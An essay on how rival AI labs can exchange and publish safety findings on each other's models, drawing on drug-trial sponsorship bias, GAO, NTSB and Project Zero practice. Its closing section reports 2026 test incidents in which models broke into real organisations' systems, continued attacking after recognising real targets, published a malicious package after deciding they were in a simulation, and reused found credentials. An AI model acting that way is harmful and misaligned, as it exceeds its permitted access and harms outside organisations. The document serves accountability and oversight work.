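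More recent trials show a similar pattern for efficacy. Among the 409 company-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Results favoured the sponsor about as often in trials that made their full protocol available (90%) as in those that didn't (84%).

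In contrast, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs showed larger effects when they had no company funding. Yet 18 of 19 company-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. This difference could be due to chance, but it shows that company-funded studies can find smaller effects and still reach more favourable conclusions. Companies need accurate numbers to decide whether to pay for human trials, which may be why their animal studies didn't exaggerate the effects.

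### When the rival runs the trial

Trials that compare two companies' drugs are closer to cross-lab evaluation, because the sponsor's product is tested against a competitor's. Heres, Davis and colleagues, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), found 42 reports of such trials for newer antipsychotics, 33 of them company-sponsored. They removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of the sponsored studies, and two physicians who didn't know who the sponsors were judged which drug came out ahead. Two other team members read the full reports to look for sources of bias.

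About nine in ten of the company-funded studies favoured the sponsor's drug, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*. For example, Eli Lilly funded five studies comparing its drug olanzapine with Janssen's risperidone, and all five favoured olanzapine.

The title of the paper by Heres and colleagues describes a circle, which can't be a true ranking. If each company had tested its drug because it was better, the winner of each pair wouldn't depend on who paid for the trial. The companies may have picked patients and doses for which their own drug did work better, but the results would still have misled a doctor choosing between the drugs.

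The researchers looked for bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording. Davis told Gulf News, in *Are drug studies fudged?*, that some trials used too low a dose of the competitor's drug, while others used statistical methods that favoured the sponsor's drug. Wording could also make a small advantage look larger. In one trial sponsored by olanzapine's maker, olanzapine and the drug it was compared with didn't differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, but the abstract emphasised olanzapine's greater efficacy.

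Rivals can object to a trial quickly. Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch* describes how Lilly's researchers presented a 28-week study in 1996 that favoured the company's drug, olanzapine, on some measures. Janssen, which sold risperidone, criticised the study's methods in a press statement the next day, then announced its own trial. Doctors had to wait about two years for that trial's first results, which were presented in 1998 and conflicted with Lilly's by indicating an advantage for risperidone.

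Similar patterns appear outside psychiatry. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) studied 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug and found that the results tended to favour the statin whose maker had paid for the trial. Flacco (2015) found that companies dominated head-to-head trials across medicine and usually got favourable results, and recommended that non-profit organisations control more large comparisons.

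The 2012 Cochrane figures give a rough idea of how much the choice of sponsor matters. Seehusen and Koren report that studies were 4.64 times as likely to have results favouring the test drug when its maker paid as when the comparison drug's maker did (confidence interval 2.08 to 10.32). For favourable conclusions, the ratio was 5.90 (2.79 to 12.49). These ratios are much larger than those comparing company-funded with independent research, as one would expect when the two sponsors want opposite answers. However, they rest on only a few papers, and the confidence intervals are wide.

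The best evidence on how a company treats a rival's product when it only writes about it comes from research on soft drinks. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. The sweetener industry paid for four of the reviews, and competitors in the sugar and water industries paid for another four.

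| Who paid for the review | Favourable results | Favourable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetener industry | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Competitors | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Non-industry or undisclosed | 1 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The last row looks odd because the researchers counted mixed results as unfavourable but inconclusive conclusions as favourable, since a review that finds no clear evidence of harm suits the sweetener industry.

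Mandrioli and colleagues found the results of two of the four competitor-funded reviews too confusing or incomplete to classify, yet both reviews reached unfavourable conclusions. One sweetener-funded review also had unclear results, but its conclusion was favourable. Three of the four reviews in each group had a high risk of bias, so methodological quality didn't distinguish the two groups. Most of the 31 reviews had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Mandrioli and colleagues concluded that competitor funding should count as a separate source of bias. Eight reviews are far too few to estimate the size of that bias, but its direction is what a testing lab's critics would predict.

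### Does wording change what readers think?

Medical researchers use the term "spin" for reporting that could mislead readers by being more optimistic than the results justify (Velde, van Heteren and colleagues, 2021, *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*). Softening a safety report is a similar problem, except that it plays down a fault instead of exaggerating a benefit.

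Spin is common. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 heart trials that failed to show a statistically significant effect on their main outcome, and reports spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. Some authors emphasised a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients that had done better. An AI report could do the same by opening with the one category of requests that a model handled safely.

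These percentages don't show that sponsors caused the spin, since researchers also want their own work to look important. Identifying spin also takes judgement. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026) acknowledges that it isn't always easy to tell a balanced presentation from an attempt to mislead.

Boutron and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 300 clinicians to test whether spin affects readers, published in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* in 2014. They took abstracts of cancer trials whose conclusions put a favourable spin on a main result that wasn't statistically significant, and rewrote them without the spin. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, read an original abstract and the rest read a rewritten one, so the wording should explain any systematic difference in their answers.

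Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was modest, and the confidence interval ran from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The same clinicians rated the trial as less rigorous, so some may have noticed that the conclusion was overstated and still been influenced by it.

Boutron and other researchers later ran three similar trials with news stories and found a larger effect on patients and carers. This is relevant to AI because many people will learn about safety tests from the news. However, policymakers and journalists may respond differently from cancer specialists reading about cancer drugs, and no known experiment of this kind has used softened AI safety findings.

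### What carries over to AI labs

In a drug trial, the same company often pays for the study, helps design it and reviews the paper, so its influence at every stage favours its own product. A cross-lab evaluation divides these roles between two companies. The testing lab may gain if the other company's model looks bad, much as the sugar industry gains from bad news about sweeteners. The tested company wants a favourable report, as a drug sponsor does. Letting the tested company review the findings could therefore correct the testing lab's bias but also introduce bias in its own favour.

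These biases won't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a lab finds that a rival's model deceived users in 40 of 1,000 conversations, but a badly configured tool caused 15 of those cases. If the rival points this out, the lab can correct the number to 25. If the rival then persuades the lab to call the remaining 25 "isolated edge cases", the report has an accurate number and a misleading description. The outcome is worse if the rival never notices the tool problem but still gets the gentler wording, because readers then see an inflated number with a reassuring description and can't work out the truth from either.

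The medical studies suggest that a rival's comments are most useful on the design of the test. Much of the bias in drug research seems to come from decisions made before anyone writes a conclusion, such as what dose of the competitor's drug to use. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when it used a scaffold built for Claude. An AI lab can repeat a faulty test in days or weeks, whereas Janssen needed about two years to answer Lilly with its own trial.

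When two labs test each other, each could go easy on the other in the hope of getting the same treatment. Their biases would then no longer offset each other, and the tested company's comments would soften a report that was already too gentle. Most drug trials aren't reciprocal, so the medical figures can't show how likely this is.

A drug sponsor usually pays for the research it reviews, while an AI company doesn't normally pay the competitor that tests its model, so the competitor should find it easier to refuse the company's comments. Anyone with API access can also rerun many AI safety tests while the model is still available, which gives both labs a reason to avoid claims that others could quickly disprove. Review by a rival could therefore affect a report less than sponsorship affects medical research, but nobody has measured its effect.

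Kasenda and colleagues could find undisclosed restrictions on publication because ethics committees had kept the trial protocols. AI labs don't have to file their testing agreements with a comparable body, so if a report doesn't mention that a lab had the right to review it, outsiders may never find out.

The sponsorship studies also can't separate the effect of company comments from everything else a sponsor does, such as choosing which drugs to test. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some drafts to company review and compare them with the rest. That isn't possible in AI yet, because only one exchange between rival labs has been documented. A lab could run a smaller check by adapting the method of Heres and colleagues. It could take the versions of its summary from before and after the rival's comments, remove the company names, and ask people who don't know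 which version is which to rate how serious the findings sound.

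## Setting the terms and running the exchange

No outside body keeps records of testing agreements between AI labs, so two labs that exchange findings have to keep their own records as they go. The procedure below has seven steps, from the first agreement to the published reply. Most of its rules come from institutions outside AI that routinely show unpublished findings to the people they criticise. No two rival labs are known to have followed the whole procedure, so how well it would suit them is a matter of judgement.

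The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and prints their comments with its own response. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, reports software flaws to the companies responsible and publishes the details after a fixed period. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents with technical help from the companies involved, but keeps them out of the analysis. British public inquiries warn people before criticising them, which critics blame for long delays.

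Project Zero most resembles a testing lab, because Google competes with some of the companies whose software it examines, such as Microsoft. The other three are public bodies. A lab needs its rival's agreement to get some of what GAO and the NTSB can demand by law.

### Agree on the terms in writing

Before testing starts, the two labs should sign a short document that lists the models, the questions the tests should answer, the deadline for comments and the people who may read the findings. It should also state what right each company has to review the findings before publication, which can range from advance notice to approval. For most tests of a public model, the right to correct factual errors and comment is enough. The testing lab should decide the final wording, which also lowers the antitrust risk.

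Company representatives who join an NTSB investigation must sign its *Certification of Party Representative*, in which they promise not to withhold relevant information and acknowledge that their company can lose its place if its actions harm the investigation. People in legal positions and anyone representing insurers or people claiming damages can't take part. The labs' lawyers will want to check for trade secrets, but they can do that without joining the engineers' discussion of what a transcript shows.

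Rival labs should copy another NTSB rule almost exactly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a company that reviews its own procedures because of an accident has to give the investigators its findings. In a cross-lab evaluation, a rival that reruns the tests should have to hand over all the new results, including any failures that the testing lab missed. Otherwise it can report only the testing lab's errors that made its model look bad.

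British inquiries show the danger of promising too much. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), the barrister Andrew Green, who had reviewed the practice for the committee, said that inquiries routinely promise at the outset to hold a full round of comments from everyone they might criticise. Unless special inquiry rules apply, the law requires only a fair chance to respond. Green thought that someone who had already answered a criticism while evidence was being gathered didn't need a second chance. In the same way, if a rival's engineers have answered a finding while going through the transcripts, the testing lab doesn't have to reopen it when the report is ready.

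A lab that tests a competitor's model without an agreement can still send its terms in writing with the results. The competitor doesn't have to accept them, but it will know what the lab plans to do with its comments.

Weak terms often cause trouble late in the process. A rival that agreed only to correct facts may ask for a quick legal read the week before publication, and the lab may find it awkward to refuse. Comments from people not named in the agreement are a warning sign, and so is a final report that answers fewer questions than the agreement listed. Vague terms can be just as harmful, as the medical protocols showed. The labs should publish their terms with the report so that readers don't have to guess what was agreed.

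### Save the findings before sharing them

The testing lab should save its scored results, the test settings and a full draft of its summary before the rival sees anything. Similarly, in an NTSB accident investigation, everyone in an investigating group, including the company staff, reviews and signs the group's notes before leaving the scene. If the group can't settle a disagreement, which is rare, the person who objects still signs but writes the objection into the notes.

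A lab can show that it hasn't altered the saved file by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a different code, and the code doesn't reveal what the file contains. But the hash only helps if the lab later agrees to hand over the file.

*Agency Protocols* (GAO, 2019) describes a better safeguard. When GAO sends a draft to an agency, it offers a copy to the members of Congress who requested the work, so someone outside both organisations can hold the text as it was before the agency commented. A testing lab could likewise give an outside evaluator a copy of its draft when it sends the draft to the rival lab.

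In a mutual exchange, both labs should save their findings before either opens the other's. If a lab makes its report harsher or gentler after seeing how the other lab treated it, the saved version will show the difference.

The lab can limit self-censorship, which a saved draft can't reveal, by deciding before it runs the tests which results the report will open with. For example, it might decide that any rate of harmful answers above 10% goes in the first paragraph.

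The easiest mistake is to save the findings too late, after someone at the rival has already complained about them in an informal call. The lab then has no record of the findings from before its first contact with the rival. Another mistake is to save the scores without the summary, because the lab can then prove that the scores stayed the same but not that the emphasis did.

### Choose what to send and who may read it

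GAO and the NTSB both let an organisation check the facts before it sees any written conclusions. After finishing its analysis, GAO meets agency officials to confirm that the key facts are current, correct and complete. It sometimes gives them a written statement of facts. GAO staff may discuss preliminary conclusions at this meeting but don't provide them in writing. The agency receives a full draft later.

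The NTSB never gives companies a role in writing the final report. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, companies verify the factual reports but don't take part in the analysis. They can submit their own view of what caused the accident, which the NTSB adds to its public file. The NTSB doesn't need the companies to agree with the factual reports, because the investigator leading each group has the final say.

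The NTSB's approach suits rival labs better than GAO's because a competitor's comments are most useful on the facts. The testing lab should send the rival the facts but not the draft report, and invite it to write its own interpretation for publication.

Accusations against people need different treatment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Protocol on Warning Letters* (2025) explains that the chair can't include explicit or significant criticism of a person without sending them a warning letter and giving them a reasonable opportunity to respond. Green described a similar test for inquiries outside those rules, based on whether the criticism could harm someone's interests, including their career or reputation. A sycophancy score is unlikely to harm any particular person in this way. But if a lab plans to write that a rival's staff hid a failure, it should send them the exact accusation and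 the evidence for it.

GAO sometimes does not ask for comments, for instance when sharing its findings early could put individuals at risk or compromise the work. A testing lab should reserve the same right, which it might need if a finding relied on one of the rival's employees who had spoken in confidence.

The testing lab also has to control who within the lab reads the findings. Before publication, Google Project Zero (2019) normally restricts its reports to its own team, including a few Google security engineers who work with it part-time. When it finds a flaw in a Google product, it uses the same reporting process an outside researcher would. An AI lab should likewise withhold unpublished findings about a competitor's model from its sales staff and from the people training its own models, except when its own models may share the flaw.

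The Code of Federal Regulations offers a useful model for the rival's obligations. A company in an NTSB investigation may pass information to colleagues who need it to address a safety problem, but it must tell the investigator in charge before making any improvement planned as a result. Rival labs need a similar rule because a developer can change a model without changing its name. If the rival adds a filter during the comment period without telling the testing lab, the lab may no longer be able to reproduce its results. The rival should be free to fix the flaw at once, but it should report the date of the change and, if possible, keep the old version available for testing.

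If a draft might leak, GAO can ask officials to read it in front of GAO staff and return every copy at the end. The officials may take notes. This would work for a few sensitive sentences in a lab's report, but engineers need their own copies of the prompts to rerun a test.

If a lab sends too much, a reporter may quote its findings or a rebuttal may appear before the report is published. The rival may also train on the test material, which is harder to notice. One sign is that the rival's next model does much better on the scenarios the lab shared than on similar ones it held back.

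Sending too little also causes problems. When British regulators investigated the collapse of the bank HBOS, they showed people extracts of the criticisms but not the documents behind them. Many then asked for the documents, and the regulators eventually released 71. Green suspected that the trouble began earlier, when witnesses hadn't seen enough evidence to answer the criticisms properly. Similarly, a lab has sent too little if its rival's first response is a long list of missing transcripts and settings.

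### Set a deadline and publish when it passes

For more than a decade, researchers at Google's Project Zero let software companies decide when to disclose a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team now gives companies 90 days to release a fix. If a company releases one by then, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it before the details are public. If the deadline passes without a fix, the team publishes the details unless the company commits to releasing one within a 14-day grace period.

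Companies mostly meet these deadlines. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix. It has made larger exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, which took 216 days. These are the team's own figures, and software companies may have become faster for other reasons too, but the contrast with the earlier approach is good evidence that a deadline helps.

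Ninety days is far too long for comments on a report, because the rival only has to check facts, not repair anything. GAO generally gives agencies 7 to 30 days to comment. It can extend this only in rare cases, when the agency shows that more time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. The U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports* forbids GAO to delay a report because an agency has missed the deadline, so GAO publishes without the comments and states why they are missing.

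The two labs should set separate deadlines for comments and fixes. Two or three weeks should be enough for comments if the rival has already seen the transcripts. For an exploitable flaw, the reporting lab can hold back the technical details for up to 90 days, or less if the rival can fix it by adding a filter. Project Zero allows only 7 days when attackers are already using a flaw.

British inquiries show how long delays can be without firm limits. Lawyers use the term Maxwellisation for the inquiries' practice of sending warning letters to people they plan to criticise. It is named after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who challenged critical official reports in court. The practice delayed the HBOS report by 14 months. According to the Treasury Committee's *Maxwellisation inquiry* page, the committee commissioned Green's review because the process had taken so much time. JUSTICE's *When Things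 Go Wrong* quotes Sir Robert Francis, who led an inquiry into failures at a hospital trust, as estimating that the letters added at least six months to his work.

The practice accounts for only some of the delay. Green examined ten financial reports and found a disproportionate delay only in the HBOS case. In a sample of six, people had one to three weeks to respond, and he considered 21 days generally sufficient. The law firm Ashurst worried that a strict timetable could be unfair. Green agreed that some people would need longer, but wanted the inquiry's chair to decide that case by case.

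Ten of the 12 report authors who gave Green evidence about the process found it generally helpful, often because it caught factual errors. Inquiry chairs gave a more mixed account in the Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing, said the replies included useful information that his team might otherwise have missed. Kate Eves, who led an inquiry into the Brook House immigration removal centre, said many recipients just repeated their evidence in slightly different ways. Both experiences support a short comment period, since recipients need less time to point out a real error than to repeat their whole defence.

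A lab can make a deadline harder to abandon by announcing it. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of filing it (Willis, 2025). The announcement names the company and the product and gives the filing date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis argued that these announcements were harmless because everyone knows complex software has flaws.

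If one AI lab announced that it had found a safety problem in a competitor's model, the news would attract a lot of attention, possibly before the competitor could check the result. The labs can avoid this by announcing the test and the publication date before they know the results. Readers will then notice if a report never appears, which makes it harder for two labs to quietly drop their criticism of each other.

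A deadline has started to fail when the rival asks for more time without offering new evidence, or requests many documents on the last day. The lab should extend the deadline only for a specific purpose, such as repeating a faulty test, and record the reason.

### Log every comment

GAO asks each agency for a single position on its findings, with reasons for any disagreement. If an explanation would materially affect the report, the agency has to include available documents with it. When a senior official comments orally, GAO writes a summary and sends it back for checking. A testing lab can use the same rules to prevent a rival's engineers from accepting a finding while the rival's press office disputes it.

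GAO normally reprints an agency's formal letter but not its "technical comments", so readers can't see every small edit. A lab shouldn't copy this omission, because small edits can matter a lot in an AI report. Changing "the model deceived users" to "the model's answers diverged from its reasoning" might look like a technical clarification, but it would change what most readers took from the finding.

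The log should therefore include every request, who made it and when, the evidence offered, the lab's decision and the final wording. The lab can group spelling corrections in one entry. The log should also record changes the lab's own staff made after the rival saw the findings, because an author may soften a sentence after a tense call even if nobody asked for the change.

Private conversations are the biggest threat to the log. If the two chief executives discuss a finding over dinner, nobody is likely to write down what they agreed. The lab can still catch any resulting change by comparing the saved draft with the final version. The authors should have to explain any difference that has no entry in the log. If confidentiality prevents the lab from publishing the full log, it can describe the restricted entries in general terms and let an outside evaluator read the originals.

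### Decide on each request by the same rule

When the rival requests a change and has shown that a statement is wrong, the lab should make the **correction**. If the statement is right but readers need another fact to understand it, the lab should add that fact as **context**. The lab should refuse **softening**, a change that would only make the finding sound less serious.

A lab can follow the rule and still publish the wrong number. Suppose a lab puts 200 risky questions to a rival's model, and its automatic grader flags 46 answers as harmful, a rate of 23%. The lab sends the rival all 200 answers and their scores. The rival disputes 10 of the flags, and the lab accepts 8 of the objections after a second look. That leaves 38 flagged answers, or 19%.

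All 8 corrections are right, but the new rate is probably too low. The rival had a strong reason to look for harmless answers that the grader had flagged, and no reason to look for harmful ones that it had missed. The lab therefore picks 50 of the 154 unflagged answers at random and checks them by hand. It finds 2 harmful ones. If the other unflagged answers are similar, the calculation is:

2 ÷ 50 × 154 ≈ 6 missed answers

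(38 + 6) ÷ 200 = 22%

The corrected rate is close to the original 23%. If the lab had stopped after accepting the rival's valid corrections, it would probably have published a less accurate number than the original.

The 22% is only an estimate, because the lab checked just 50 of the 154 answers. With 95% confidence, the number of missed answers among the 154 lies between 2 and 18, which would put the overall rate between 20% and 28%. The lab should check all 154 in a test this small, but would need a larger random sample if there were thousands of conversations.

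The lab should mix the disputed answers in with the others so that the people checking them don't know which ones the rival disputed. It should also correct its own model's score in the same way as the rival's. If the grader wrongly marked polite refusals as harmful in the rival's results, it may well have done the same with the lab's own model.

The rival in the example then also asks the lab to mention that the safety filters were off, to replace "often" with "sometimes", and to move the result to an appendix.

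The note about filters is context that belongs next to the number. The lab can confirm it from the test settings, and without it readers might assume that customers would see harmful answers at the same rate. If the rival also claims that its filters would have blocked most of these answers, it should provide test results or make the claim in its own reply.

Replacing "often" with "sometimes", as the rival asks, would soften the finding rather than correct it, because the rival hasn't shown that "often" is wrong. It would be a correction if the lab had described a similar rate in its own model as "sometimes". Both words are vague, so the lab should write "in about 22% of answers" instead.

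Moving the result to an appendix also softens the report, because fewer people would read it there even though the evidence hasn't changed. If the lab decided before testing that a rate this high would go in the opening paragraph, it can point to that decision and refuse to move the result.

The log for this example might look like this:

| Request | Evidence from the rival | Type | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
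| Remove 10 harmful flags | The 10 answers, with reasons | Correction | Accepted 8, refused 2 |
| Mention that filters were off | Test settings | Context | Accepted, placed beside the rate |
| Replace "often" with "sometimes" | None | Softening | Refused, gave the percentage instead |
| Move the result to an appendix | None | Softening | Refused |
| Check unflagged answers (lab's own decision) | Not applicable | Correction | Added an estimated 6 missed cases |

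Only the change in the last row made the finding more serious, and it came from the lab. When every accepted change in a log favours the rival, it is usually because nobody looked for errors in the other direction.

### Publish the reply and explain the redactions

When an agency disagrees with a finding, GAO notes the disagreement in its report, states its own position, and typically reprints the agency's letter in an appendix. A testing lab should do the same with a rival's reply, printing it unedited unless it contains something dangerous, such as a working jailbreak. Readers can then see the objection in the rival's own words and judge the testing lab's answer.

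If the reply contains claims the lab can't check in time, the lab can add that it hasn't tested them. If the rival doesn't reply, the lab should follow GAO and explain the absence of a reply, giving the date it sent the findings.

Confidential material is more difficult. GAO lets agencies decide what is classified or sensitive, which makes sense for military secrets but would give a rival lab too much power. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the NTSB more control. Companies must mark each page that contains confidential commercial information, but the NTSB can publish that information if it is needed to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or the NTSB's conclusion about the cause. The NTSB must first let the company comment and give it at least 10 days' notice.

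A private lab that has promised to keep a rival's secrets can't decide on its own to publish them, so the contract has to say how to settle disputes over confidential passages. The rival should mark these passages before the comment deadline and explain why each is confidential. If the labs disagree about a passage that supports an important finding, an outside evaluator who has signed the same confidentiality terms can decide. Such disputes should be rare in tests of a public model.

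The report should also include a redaction statement like those METR has published, and the statement should name any conclusion whose supporting evidence was cut. "We removed three of the eight transcripts behind our finding on deception" lets readers judge how much support remains, which they can't do from "We removed minor confidential details." If a report makes a serious claim but prints no evidence for it and mentions no redaction, too much has probably been cut or too little explained.

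### Proposals for coordinated disclosure of AI flaws

This procedure is meant for two companies that can negotiate with each other. But most people who find flaws in AI models don't work for a rival lab, and a flaw in one company's model may also affect several other companies' models.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI lags far behind software security in flaw reporting. It proposes that researchers use standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement, and that developers set up disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect researchers from legal action. It also proposes shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone the flaw might affect.

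Rival labs could adopt a standard report immediately. If each report included the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and how often the problem occurred, the tested company could reproduce the result without spending a week asking questions. Legal protection for the testing lab would also reduce the leverage the tested company has from controlling API access. But a developer worried about distillation may hesitate to offer that protection to a competitor unless the two agree to limit the number of conversations.

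*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed an independent panel to settle disputes. Software researchers may have less need for one, since Google Project Zero rarely disagrees with developers about how serious a flaw is. An AI developer can more easily claim that a model is behaving as intended, particularly when the complaint is about sycophancy or excessive refusals.

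When a software company says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details along with an assessment of the company's response. A testing lab could publish the details of a behavioural tendency in the same way, but not a prompt that extracts instructions for a weapon.

Sending reports to every affected company also has drawbacks. Google Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. This is a serious objection to the shared infrastructure that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A lab could reduce the risk by sending all developers a short alert without the prompts, and giving the prompts only to those whose models it has shown to be vulnerable.

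In discussing incident reports to authorities, the Frontier Model Forum warned in May 2026 against timelines that don't allow for thorough analysis. A rushed warning to a rival could also have engineers looking for a problem that doesn't exist. The lab should reproduce an exploitable flaw before sending the alert, then finish its analysis while the rival works on a fix.

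## How developers differ in what they disclose and when

How a company handles its own bad news partly indicates how it would treat a rival's findings. The evidence comes mostly from the companies' own documents, METR's reviews and press coverage of hacking incidents in 2026. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a documented exchange with a competitor, so the best evidence for Google, Meta and Musk's xAI (also named SpaceXAI) is what they publish about themselves.

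### Five developers compared

All five companies publish system cards, though some call them model cards or evaluation reports. The table covers major models since early 2025. "None known" means only that no public example has been found.

| Developer | System card at launch | Outside testers' results | Safety tests of rivals' models | Outside review of its own risk report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
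| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with testers named | Yes | Yes, by METR since October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Usually, but not for GPT-4.1 | Yes, with testers named | Yes | None known |
| Google | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on time for Gemini 3 Pro | In summary | None known | None known |
| Meta | Yes for Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | None known | None known |
| xAI | Late for Grok 4, on time for Grok 4.1 | Unclear | None known | None known |

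Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Anthropic's report on the 2025 exercise later provided some of the information a system card would have included.

Meta now discloses more than it used to. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the evidence behind the company's decision to launch the first Muse Spark model, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others.

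A system card can include criticism from outsiders. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model. In June 2025, Anthropic also published a study that tested 16 models, including some from Google, Meta and xAI, for blackmail and similar behaviour.

Google and Meta let outsiders examine them. Both took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risk that AI agents inside these companies could go rogue. xAI did not take part. METR's redaction statement covered all four participants together.

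The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford University, independently compares developers. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The average across 13 companies was about 41. But many of the points are for information about training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a company could score well without disclosing a hacking incident.

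System cards also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI made this complaint at a briefing in September 2026, as reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). He said that models inside the labs hadn't necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the tests published before a launch might not represent how a company had used the model. In November, METR disclosed that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen.

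### Four companies and one testing vendor

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests run with the same vendor, the Tel Aviv startup Irregular. This makes it possible to compare how the four companies disclosed very similar events.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told this in their instructions, but the test environment was connected to the internet. In one scenario, Irregular also gave its made-up target company a name that matched a real website, and some models attacked that website.

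| Company | When it learned | When the public learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | Company post |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | Company post |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | Statement to reporters |
| Google | July | 18 September | Confirmation after a newspaper report |

**Anthropic** searched its test runs for incidents after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three organisations. Anthropic told Irregular and tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July, then published three days later.

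Anthropic attributed the internet access to a misunderstanding with its testing partner. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but also disclosed details that weakened its case. Claude Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on fifteen real systems.

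**OpenAI** blamed a "testing-environment misconfiguration". OpenAI (2026) said that one of its models had exploited the real website and operated it using credentials the model found. OpenAI stressed that the model hadn't needed a sophisticated escape.

The same post covered a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and some of them went beyond the agreed targets. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI published the next day. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model. OpenAI attributed the rest to "another lab" without naming it, although OpenAI's own model had reused a login token that the other lab's agent had left in public. The post came unusually close to reporting on a competitor's model.

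Meta blamed the vendor most directly. According to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), a spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had let one of Meta's models reach the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the target shared its name with a real company. Meta didn't identify the model (SiliconANGLE, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*, 2026), but The Information did.

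Sources disagree slightly about the date. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, placed The Information's report on Thursday 6 August, while CNN and a later Senate letter dated Meta's disclosure to 5 August. Meta promised Osmonbekov's magazine, Fortune, a "full retrospective", but none is known to have appeared.

**Google** said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it in September, when it confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, the model guessed a password at one company, which shared the fictional target's name, and entered the other two with credentials it had found in public repositories.

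Google told the *Journal* that it hadn't considered the incidents worth disclosing because they had caused the affected companies no harm. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reported that Google didn't regard them as misalignment either, since the model had stopped each time once it realised the target was real. Google said it had notified the companies and the authorities. It also said the Gemini model responsible wasn't the latest, but didn't identify it.

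### Irregular's account

On the day Google confirmed the incidents, Irregular said that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. The second claim can't be quite right for Anthropic, which found the incidents itself and told Irregular.

The claim that there was only one issue also needs qualifying. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced it to a single test scenario, the one with the shared company name, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios. A shared name played no part in the incident with the malicious software package or the one in which a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. The incidents did all involve unintended internet access. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argued that they were therefore more about managing a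 supplier than about four labs losing control of four models. That is a fair account of how the models got internet access, but it doesn't explain why some models stopped when they recognised a real target and others didn't.

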